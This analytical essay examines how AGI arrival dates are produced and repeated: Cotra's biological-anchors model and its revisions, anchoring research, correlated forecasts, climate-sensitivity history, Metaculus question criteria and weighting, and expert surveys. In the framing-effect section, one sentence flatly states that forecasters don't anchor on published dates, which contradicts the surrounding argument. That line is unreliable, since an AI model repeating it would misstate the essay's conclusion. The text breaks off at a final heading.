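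Alexander's 2022 summary for Astral Codex Ten is the exception. He gives the rate, traces it to one paper on image recognition, and explains why Cotra slowed it down. But he also includes the claim that the model "isn't very sensitive" to algorithmic progress. He attributes this to an imaginary Open Philanthropy spokesman from Yudkowsky's 2021 essay and does not dispute it.

His own experiment with Cotra's spreadsheet may have made the claim seem plausible. He changed the weights on the hypotheses, cut the ceiling on spending from 1% of a national economy to 0.1%, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, and slowed the fall in the price of computation. He also sped up algorithmic progress to roughly the rate in the image-recognition paper. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much".

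The median hardly moved when Alexander changed several inputs at once, but that is poor evidence that each input hardly matters, because the effects partly cancelled out. Faster algorithms bring the date forward, while lower spending, slower economic growth and slower price falls push it back. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress would have moved the date earlier, by something like eight years if effective compute grows at a constant rate.

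Smaller details also changed, even within the work of one careful populariser. The evolution hypothesis requires 10⁴¹ FLOP in the report and in the main part of Alexander's 2022 summary, but 10⁴³ further down the same post. In his 2026 post the figure is 10⁴⁵, which is 10,000 times the report's, and the six hypotheses have become five. These changes don't affect the median, because the evolution hypothesis has only a 10% weight.

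### How a bound became another date

Karnofsky introduced his lay summary as one of four posts about technical reports "focused almost entirely on forecasting one number", the year of transformative AI. In a later follow-up for sceptics, he denied that Cotra's method could find that year. He argued that a climate model tries to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, whereas Cotra's model leaves out already identifiable factors that are almost certain to matter.

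Karnofsky also thought AI would almost certainly not arrive the way the model assumes, through a single enormous training run. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work, until some combination of them could automate enough of science.

He therefore used the report to work out which probabilities a reasonable person could defend. For each of three dates, he gave his own probability and a range. He would struggle to understand the reasoning of anyone whose probability fell outside that range.

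| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Lowest he could sympathise with | Highest he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 40–50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third | 80–90% |

Karnofsky's 2060 median began as a feeling that he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most subjects he would translate that feeling into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. In his earlier summary, he had written that the forecast in Cotra's report was more likely to be too late than too early, but that he preferred to err on the late side.

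Karnofsky's range describes a forecast much better than a single year does, because it shows how far he thought honest disagreement could go. But its limits depended on the same growth rates as Cotra's median, so errors in the model's inputs affected both. John Crox's 2025 recalculation put AGI at 2030. A forecaster who took that as a median for transformative AI would give it a probability of more than 50% by 2036, which is outside the range Karnofsky could sympathise with.

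Very little of this survived in Epoch AI's review. Epoch quoted his three probabilities accurately, but it wanted a complete curve for every forecast to compare them. It fitted a smooth curve to his figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. That curve gives a 24% chance by 2030, a 10th percentile of 2024 and a 90th percentile of 2241.

Karnofsky had published none of these numbers. A 24% chance by 2030 does not strictly contradict "more than 10%" by 2036, but he had described arrival by 2036 as depending on several uncertain developments. Two points in the second half of the century can't determine the shape of the curve over the next ten years. Epoch warned that its fit would miss important aspects of what he believed, but anyone who took only the row from its table would not see that warning.

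The review also combined Cotra's model with four others. Epoch's staff gave hers half of the total weight, but three of the others had medians after 2100, and the weighted average came out at 2089. None of the five models had a median near that date. (Epoch presented the weights as a rough guide to how much its staff trusted each model, and not as their final views on timelines.)

In a comment on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo had complained about people averaging a date from her model with one from economic trends. He thought they should instead start from her framework, change the inputs they disagreed with, and add whatever it left out. When people asked for his own timelines, he told them to read the report first if they hadn't, and otherwise explained where he disagreed with its inputs.

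### New inputs, then new models

Kokotajlo followed his own advice. He later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet one input at a time, changing each to the value he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. He kept the whole structure of Cotra's model and changed only the numbers, which moved the date about twenty years earlier.

Davidson kept Cotra's training requirement but let AI speed up its own development, whereas Cotra had chosen in advance how fast algorithms and chips would improve. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and assumed that AI could perform more of them as effective compute grew. Automating those tasks adds to the total research effort, which improves software and chips and so raises effective compute again. But each improvement takes more effort than the last, so progress does not have to keep accelerating.

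Davidson's result is usually given as 2043, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 "with the parameter settings chosen by Davidson". Both are probably right, because 2043 is the Monte Carlo median and 2040 appears to come from a single run with his best guesses. Even specialists were therefore giving two different dates for this successor to Cotra's model within a few years of its publication.

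Davidson published in early 2023, but an engineer on the project wrote in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the basic model and argument were in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson spent another year adding features, answering feedback and checking that the results held up. So people inside Open Philanthropy were already revising the method when Alexander published his summary with its date of 2052.

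Epoch AI's GATE, a model of automation and the economy, also uses Cotra's approach to estimate the training requirement and includes the automation of research. It gives 2034 when every input is set to a middle value. Like Davidson's 2040, this date comes from a single run.

The AI Futures Project departed furthest from the original. Its forecasters use measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, judged by the time the task takes a human, and no longer compare AI with the brain to estimate how much effective compute it needs. The measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The forecasters extend the trend in these measurements until AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, then model how quickly it acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

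The project keeps two parts of Cotra's approach, effective compute and the attempt to forecast AI from the growth of its inputs. It also varied its model's inputs across simulations, which addresses one of the main faults in her range. In its history of the subject, the project lists Cotra, Davidson and GATE under one method and its own model under another, though it acknowledges following them in modelling the growth of training compute.

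### Did the inputs or the date come first?

Kokotajlo regards his later work as building on Cotra's. In the thread under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter replied that Kokotajlo's models obviously did not, and that crediting her was strange. Whether that is fair depends on which model the commenter meant. The 2030 forecast came directly from her spreadsheet, but almost nothing biological is left in the AI Futures Model. Someone who had never read Cotra could have built much of that model from METR's data, though her report may still have taught Kokotajlo how to think about the problem.

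A more damaging objection in the same thread was that if one method can produce either 2030 or 2050, the forecaster must be starting from intuition and then looking for inputs that fit it. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had shifted his intuitions. He admitted that this was hard to establish, and that intuition was still central to how he used models.

In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader of Alexander's 2026 post raised a similar suspicion about Cotra herself. The reader suggested that social pressure might have more or less settled her answer in advance, and that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, some other input would have changed to keep the date sounding reasonable. The reader was unsure whether this had happened and did not accuse her of deception.

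The critics are right that the framework allows a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo got 2030 from it, Alexander got 2065, and Hadshar's rerun with superforecasters' inputs gave about 2090. Anyone who wanted a particular year in that range could probably find inputs that sounded defensible. Hadshar's result is harder to explain this way, because the tournament forecasters had estimated spending and prices separately and weren't adjusting them to produce a date.

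In at least one documented case, Kokotajlo also sided with a model over his intuition. In December 2025 he wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the model's dates were later than his instincts suggested, that his instincts were probably wrong, and that he had lengthened his timelines as a result. He still gave some weight to his sense that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away. The model was his own group's, many of its inputs were intuitive guesses, and he wrote this years after he used Cotra's spreadsheet. But it is better evidence than his recollection of 2020, because he recorded the disagreement at the time.

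Even if Cotra or Kokotajlo began with a date in mind, writing down their inputs let other people check them. Crox could compare Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with Epoch's measurements and find that it was far too low. If Cotra had published only "2050", critics could have called it too late but could not have identified which of her assumptions was responsible.

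## Do forecasters anchor on dates that others have published?

Kokotajlo could list which of Cotra's inputs he had changed, but most people who give a date for AGI have no spreadsheet showing how they reached it. They may have heard 2050 from a report, or 2035 from a friend, and settled on something nearby. Psychologists have shown many times that people anchor on numbers in this way. There is much less evidence that forecasters do it with AI dates, and most of it comes from forecasters' own accounts of how they chose them.

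### What laboratory experiments found

In the best-known experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

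People can also anchor on a number they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median answer was 512 when the problem on the blackboard started with 1 × 2 × 3, and 2,250 when it started with 8 × 7 × 6. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups stayed far too close to the result of their first few multiplications.

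Tversky and Kahneman thought that something similar makes people's ranges too narrow. Someone asked for a 98% interval tends to start from a best estimate and adjust too little. In most of the studies they reviewed, the true value fell outside such intervals about 30% of the time, and statistically sophisticated people made the same mistake.

Later research has mostly confirmed the basic effect. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, report that it remains after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. They also cite a review of studies on what people are willing to pay, which found more moderate effects that were weaker when the anchor was openly random. This suggests that some apparent bias comes from people treating the number as a hint.

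Holm and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which they asked 732 people online about the price of a hotel room in Rome. They first asked most participants whether the average price was higher or lower than an anchor of either $134 or $546. Some participants then gave a single average, while others gave a distribution of prices. The gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups was 2.4 times larger for the single averages than for the distributions. But people who had seen either anchor gave narrower distributions than people who had seen none, and their distributions leaned towards the anchor.

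If the same is true of AI forecasts, asking people for a whole distribution would reduce the influence of a published date such as 2050 without removing it. A forecaster who had seen the date might also give a narrower range than one who hadn't. But the finding may not apply to AGI forecasts, because hotel prices are a very different subject and can be looked up.

### Has anyone tested this with AI dates?

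There seems to be no published experiment in which forecasters saw a date for AGI and then gave their own. The closest is a study of the American public by Menon and Zhang. In March 2024 they randomly assigned adults to read that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date.

According to ScienceBlog, the earlier dates made people expect automation only a little sooner and barely changed their support for policies such as retraining programmes. People given the 2060 forecast worried more about job losses in the next ten years than people given the 2026 forecast. The researchers suspect that many participants didn't believe the 2026 forecast. In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, they describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn".

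This is some evidence against strong anchoring, but the participants were estimating effects on jobs, not the arrival of AGI, and few of them are likely to have followed AI forecasting. People who do follow it might change their estimates less, because they already have a view, or more, because they respect the person who published the date. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts' opinions did not change significantly after they read short texts about AI risk, but those texts were arguments and the questions were not about dates.

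Surveys of AI researchers include a randomised test of a related effect, which is whether the way a question is framed changes the forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), half of the respondents said how many years it would take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers describe how the event's probability rises over time, so they should agree on average.

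Forecasters don't anchor on dates that others have published. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey in which researchers asked for years gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for probabilities. Someone whose answer to the probability question implied 40 years would say about 17 if asked for years. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes the same pattern among AI experts and online workers in 2016.

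Anchoring may be part of the explanation. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values that they thought had a one in ten chance of being too high or too low. When a second group judged the odds for those values, the median was 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, as if people had started from even odds or from the value in the question. This effect would make researchers' curves flatter, but it does not obviously explain why the curves would also be later. The surveys do show that the wording of a question can cut the number of years experts forecast by more than half, so it would be surprising if a well-known date had no effect on their answers.

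### Whom do people say they follow?

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most, second most and third most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported that respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano formed a middle group. Weighting first choices more heavily than third choices hardly changed the results.

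Clarke had expected respondents to follow Metaculus and the large surveys of AI researchers more than they did. Respondents mostly followed individuals, some of whom relied on similar arguments, so Clarke also counted Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological-anchors report as one cluster. Someone who named Cotra first and Karnofsky second might have had little more evidence than someone who named only Cotra.

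Anyone who saw the survey could answer it, so it probably attracted people with a particular interest in timelines. Clarke suspected that some respondents named themselves because having your own view is "cool". A commenter replied that this could happen even in an anonymous survey, since people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no view, and suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" Respondents also had to decide for themselves how thoroughly they must check a borrowed view before it counts as their own.

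Respondents to the survey gave names but not dates, so it can't show whether the people who followed Cotra had medians close to hers. It also can't show that they were attached to 2050, because Cotra had moved her median to 2040 two months earlier, and anyone really following her would have moved too.

### Five forecasters who are really one

Clarke had argued for the survey in an earlier post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). Many people report a median for AGI, but Clarke suspected that only a small fraction have worked one out themselves, and the rest rarely say whose median they are repeating. Listeners then treat each median as separate evidence, even though all of them may come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke worried that people would become too confident in their dates, and that groups who mostly talk to each other would converge without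 good reason.

Suppose five people each tell you their median for AGI is 2045, and you have no other evidence. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that errors in careful estimates follow a bell curve centered on zero, and that 80% of these estimates fall within fifteen years of the truth. A single estimate then gives you an 80% interval from 2030 to 2060.

If all five people reached 2045 separately, their errors would partly cancel out and you could be much more confident. But if all five took the year from the same report, you still have only one estimate. Most real cases are somewhere in between, because people who do their own work still read the same papers. The general formula is:

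variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Here σ² is the variance of one estimate, n is the number of estimates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent estimates and 1 for copies.

| How the five estimates are related | 80% interval | Chance of AGI before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 2038–2052 | 0.2% |
| Partly shared evidence (ρ = 0.5) | 2033–2057 | 5% |
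| All copied from one source (ρ = 1) | 2030–2060 | 10% |

The median is 2045 in every row, so a listener who tracks only medians would not notice the mistake of treating five copies of one forecast as five independent forecasts. That mistake would reduce the chance of AGI before 2030 from one in ten to one in five hundred.

A copied forecast can still be right. In a comment on Clarke's post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that around 2018 more than a dozen people had said that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When Gaensbauer asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it, and the belief turned out to originate with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, although the people who repeated it had added no evidence beyond Hassabis's own view.

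Clarke suggests that people say where their median comes from, for example that they put their own numbers into Cotra's framework or that they just trust her. This helps only if they know where it comes from. Another commenter pointed out that when someone says AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they are really deferring to the speaker. Clarke admitted to often making this mistake.

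### Lifland's record

Lifland has published a better record of his changes of mind than almost anyone else in the field. The AI Futures Project lists his median dates for AGI since 2021 alongside Kokotajlo's, with Lifland's reasons where he remembers them.

| Date | Lifland | Kokotajlo | What Lifland says moved him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 2029 | (Starting view, close to Karnofsky's) |
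| July 2022 | 2050 | 2029 | Faster progress than he expected on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 2027 | Probably progress such as GPT-4, perhaps Cotra's update |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 2027 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 2027 | Early versions of his own model, and another benchmark |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 | Two finished versions of the model |
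| July 2025 | 2033 | 2028 | Partly corrections to the model |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2030 | Early results from a new model |

Lifland described his 2021 view as roughly the same as Karnofsky's, and used Karnofsky's three probabilities to express it. He also assumed that people who work on AI and AI safety tend to favour short timelines, and corrected for this to avoid following the people around him. Over the next four years he moved towards their views anyway, and the gap between his median and Kokotajlo's shrank from 31 years to three.

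We would see this if Lifland had anchored on his colleagues' dates, but also if he had only responded to the evidence. Language models improved quickly over those years, and a forecaster with a median of 2060 had more to correct than one with a median of 2029. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how far Lifland would have moved his median if he had seen the same evidence but never heard anyone else's date.

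Lifland's stated reasons don't show whether he anchored on other people's dates either. Cotra's 2022 update contained arguments as well as a new median, and Lifland doesn't say which affected him. He also wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he changed his median in January 2024. His later entries are easier to interpret because he names a model or a benchmark. In 2025 he pushed his median back by two years, partly because of corrections to his model, and then by another two when a new model gave a later date. But Kokotajlo, who worked on the same project, also moved to a later date, so the two may have influenced each other.

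The influence also went from Lifland to Kokotajlo. When Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, his main stated reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. He added that he probably found it convincing because a slowdown in one kind of training had already changed his intuitions. Few forecasters are this open about what changed their minds.

An experiment could give better evidence of anchoring, but its designers would have to decide how much a published date ought to move people's forecasts. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins discusses a study that tried to induce anchoring by telling participants that an AI model was 85% accurate, when it was 66.5% accurate on the test cases. People who relied on the model did worse than they could have, but relying on advice that you believe is 85% accurate is not obviously a bias.

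One reader of Clarke's 2022 post proposed asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's and then asking again. The second answer could be compared with the result of multiplying the person's original odds by the other person's. Multiplying the odds assumes that participants had no earlier evidence about the claim, so the test would not suit most people who follow AI.

A more practical test would randomly vary both the date and its source, and check whether people respond as much to a number alone as to a reason. *Fooling with facts* (2019) used a similar design in a mobile forecasting game. Players who didn't know they were in an experiment saw either a factual hint or a staff member's prediction.

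### When everyone can see the crowd's forecast

Metaculus users can usually see the community prediction before they enter their own. It is often sensible for newcomers to stay close to it, since the combined forecast of many people tends to be more accurate than one person's guess. But their forecasts then become part of the community prediction. If many people do this, the number of forecasters grows much faster than the amount of independent evidence, as in the example of the five copies.

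Metaculus hides the community prediction for a time when a question opens, so that the first forecasts don't sway later ones. Hiding it can't do much to prevent anchoring on the site's best-known AGI question, which has been open since 2020, because anyone who follows the subject has probably already seen the predicted date elsewhere.

Scoring is a further problem, because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050. The 2022 tournament that supplied Hadshar's inputs dealt with this through reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists these incentives among the tournament's unusual features. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to use a famous date even if they think it is wrong, as long as they expect others to use it. Even with these incentives, superforecasters gave 2060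 for the arrival of advanced AI, while the experts gave 2046.

Organisers can also collect answers before people see each other's. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys and describes both this method and a newer panel that questions the same experts repeatedly. Both methods let organisers see who changed their answers and when, but not what the experts would have said before reading any published forecasts.

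### A range that lasted forty years

Climate science has a much longer record of how a published estimate can persist or change. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. In 1979 a report led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C, based largely on two early climate models, which gave 2°C and 4°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 but returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2020).

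Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues studied the early history of the climate sensitivity range in 1998. According to the summary of their work in *Boundary Objects* (2022), modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models, and assessment reports then used it as shorthand for expected warming. The IPCC's chair presented the range to governments at the first UN climate conference in 1995. Once policymakers relied on it, scientists had a new reason to keep estimating it. Scientists and policymakers could use the same figures without agreeing on exactly what they meant, which makes the range more like a shared reference point than a bias in anyone's judgement.

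Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had anchored policymakers on expected outcomes and drawn attention away from extreme ones. They did not test whether the reports had this effect on readers.

In *The perception of climate sensitivity*, Ikefuji and Magnus (2020) tried to infer what the IPCC's scientists believed before they looked at the evidence. They compared the range in the 2013 report with fifteen of the studies behind it, whose medians ran from 0.7 to 3.4°C, and inferred a prior belief of between 3 and 4°C. This prior could reflect attachment to an old number, but some of it may be evidence from climate models. Most of the fifteen studies used temperature records or evidence from the distant past, while climate models pointed to higher values.

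An estimate can also stay the same for good reasons. The IPCC returned to 1.5°C in 2013 because new studies of past warming pointed to about 2°C, while models and research on physical processes pointed higher. In Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler disagrees that an unchanged range means little progress. Once scientists found out why the methods disagreed, a 2020 assessment narrowed the range to 2.6–4.1°C. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* also give a narrower range than before, with a best estimate of 3°C.

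AI dates have been less stable. Cotra moved her median by ten years within two years of publishing it, and Lifland moved his by 25 years in about three. Forecasters may well follow each other, but they have not kept 2050 the way climate assessments kept 1.5–4.5°C. AI forecasting also has no equivalent of the IPCC, whose reports gave one estimate official standing. The figure governments heard in 1995 was a range, so people can remember and repeat a range for decades if experts give them one.

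## What does the AGI date on a forecasting platform measure?

There is no official estimate of when AGI will arrive, so people who want a single date often take it from Metaculus, where anyone can register and enter a forecast. Most of these dates come from two questions, one about "weakly general" AI and one about AGI proper. Their medians have at times been almost fifteen years apart. Each question is about when one system will pass four particular tests, so neither median is quite a forecast of human-level AI.

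### Four tests for each question

| | Weakly general AI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-only contest | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions called MMLU |
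| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Practical skill | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

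For *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) chose four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of them as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, GPT-4 with passing the SAT and GPT-4.5 with passing a weak Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

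Mollick's count was not a ruling by Metaculus, and there are reasons to doubt it. He credits three different models, but the question requires a single system to do everything. Only a model's developer knows how many SAT exams were in its training data. The Turing test is also stricter than it looks, because Metaculus's administrators have interpreted it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The 2023 post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called it the hardest of the four for this reason. A judge who knows about chatbots can ask for something that they are trained to refuse.

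Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus wording, lists three ways a system can meet the AGI conditions. Someone can demonstrate all four abilities, the developers can state confidently and credibly that their system has them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The question then resolves to the date the developers first publicly described the system, which may be well before the ruling.

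The date partly depends on whether anyone runs the tests. A company that sells coding assistants has little reason to train one to play an Atari game from 1984. If no company tries to pass the tests or claims that its system could, the question could stay open for years after a capable system exists.

Metaculus has also changed the AGI question. It opened in 2020, but its conditions include a programming benchmark released in 2021, so at least part of the wording must be newer than the first forecasts. Both questions were still open in early 2026. The AGI question's exam and programming tests are probably now easier to pass than its robot test.

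80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers advice organisation, criticises the AGI definition as both too strict and too lenient. The definition requires robotics, so an AI could do most remote office work and still fail to meet it. But it does not require the ability to complete long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

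### How 1,800 forecasts become one date

Each Metaculus user enters a whole distribution of dates. The site keeps only the latest one from each person and combines them into a weighted average, with more weight on recent forecasts. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the weight of forecast number *n* is proportional to

e^√n

The AGI question has been open for years, and about 1,800 people had forecast it by October 2025. With that many forecasts, this formula gives the newest 100 about 70% of the total weight and the newest 200 more than 90%. Most of the 1,800 therefore have almost no influence on the date, though the large number of participants makes the date look like a broad consensus.

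Averaging the distributions also combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people, and the resulting curve doesn't show how much of the spread comes from each. In early 2026, JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines* mistakenly took a 25th percentile of 2027 to mean that "one in four forecasters" expected AGI by then. The curve would reach 25% in 2027 if a quarter of the forecasters were certain of AGI by then and the rest gave it no chance, but also if every forecaster gave it a 25% chance.

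The range Metaculus displays runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It is much narrower than an 80% interval, and forecasters estimate an even chance that the true date is outside it.

Participants choose themselves, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. They also get no feedback, because Metaculus can't score their forecasts until the question resolves, and the weak question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. Metaculus has a good record on near-term political and economic events, but no forecaster has a track record on this question yet.

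### The record so far

The early medians for both questions come from a 2023 news article in The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Later medians come from 80,000 Hours, the JLW newsletter and Metaculus. The dates in brackets are the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | AGI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 50 years away | The Decoder, 80,000 Hours |
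| About 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 (25% by 2027) | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2025 | 2026 (2025–2029) | – | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | February 2027 (November 2025–December 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026–May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028–June 2045) | Metaculus |
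| February 2026 | – | 2033 (25% by 2029) | 80,000 Hours |
| Early 2026, after February's model releases | About 2027 | 2031 (25% by 2027) | JLW Newsletter |

The AGI median changed most between 2022 and 2023, when it moved about 26 years earlier in roughly one year. ChatGPT came out in that period, and 80,000 Hours thinks it caused many people to shorten their estimates. The medians then moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

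The 2026 move reflected real news. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) points to coding agents that suddenly became good enough to work on a project unsupervised. He also points to the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. Anthropic's annualized revenue had also reached $47 billion by May.

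But hardly any of this bears on the eight tests in the Metaculus questions. Revenue, for example, does not show whether a robot can build a model car. Forecasters who move their dates earlier because coding agents have improved may expect those agents to speed up robotics research, or they may be forecasting AGI as they understand it without reading the conditions closely. The median does not show which explanation is right, and users can also change how they read a question without any new evidence.

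Changes in who takes part are also hard to rule out. Between February and September 2025, the number of people who had forecast the weak question rose by only 84, from 1,591 to 1,675, but with Metaculus's weights those newcomers would have about two-thirds of the influence if none of the earlier forecasters had updated. Some surely did, but the site's totals don't show how many.

The effect of evidence is easier to see when the same people are followed over time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked the published medians of thirteen individuals, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra. Everyone on its chart who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. New participants joining can't explain that shift, but the forecasters read each other's work and may have influenced one another.

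The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger group, 264 experts and superforecasters, in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. It asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means the technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. So people did respond to the year's news, but three-quarters of them stayed within one point of their first answer. Metaculus gives heavy weight to the most recently updated forecasts, which may partly explain its large swings.

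### What people keep when they cite it

80,000 Hours gives more detail than most citations do. It quotes two points from the AGI forecast, describes flaws in the definition and warns about who makes the forecasts. But its page contains three versions of the forecast. The text gives the February 2026 figures, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, while the summary table still gives the January 2025 figure of 25% by 2027. A caption puts AGI five years away, though 2033 was seven years away when the text was updated.

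The Decoder's headline, "human-like AI by 2026", used the median date for the weak question. The article explains some of the tests and gives the later date for AGI, October 2031. The Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), has the word "weak" in its summary but not in its headline. A reader who saw only the headline might now think that Metaculus was wrong about human-level AI, but its users had given even odds that by 2026 a system would pass a set of tests that included passing a school maths exam and finishing an old video game.

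Some summaries combine the two questions. Longterm Wiki's table of the "Metaculus median" starts in the 2070s, where the AGI question stood in 2020, and ends in November 2027, which can only come from the weak question. This makes the forecast appear to have moved more than forty years earlier, although the AGI question alone had moved by fewer than forty.

A FutureSearch chart has a similar problem. It shows Metaculus next to individual forecasters under one definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch concedes that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the people included. It is also a stretch for Metaculus, because its question includes building a model car, which is not purely cognitive work.

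### The same researchers, six decades apart

AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for every *occupation*. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives medians of 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations in the 2023 survey.

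An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so it is odd that the second date is 63 years later than the first. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined a few jobs, such as priest, that people would keep even if machines were better at them, or may not have thought very carefully. Adamczewski found that the earlier date has been reported far more widely, which helps explain why 2047 became the headline year.

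As in the earlier surveys, researchers who gave years expected automation sooner than those who gave probabilities. The median raw answers differ by decades again:

| Milestone | Researchers who gave years | Researchers who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 50% in 20 years (2043) | 50% within 40 years (2063) |
| All occupations | 50% in 70 years (2093) | 10% within 50 years (2073) |

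The survey's 2047 date comes from fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the probabilities for each year, so it need not be a date that anyone gave. Adamczewski used the median probability for each year instead. If nine people give a 1% chance of automation by some date and the tenth gives 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%. At the low end of the curve, a few confident people raise the average in this way, so it gives earlier dates than the median does.

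Adamczewski also pooled the two milestones into a combined forecast of 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The survey's own curve for tasks reached 20% in 2031, so two reasonable analyses of the same survey differ by 17 years at the 20% mark.

Adamczewski's figures are no more definitive than the originals. He had moderate confidence that pooling the milestones was an improvement and very low confidence in using the median. It is also unclear what event the 2073 date refers to, since nobody gave a forecast for a mixture of tasks and occupations. He was most confident about showing how much the researchers disagreed, which a summary like "The experts expect AGI in 2047" hides. For automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

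### LEAP's 2050 depends on a condition

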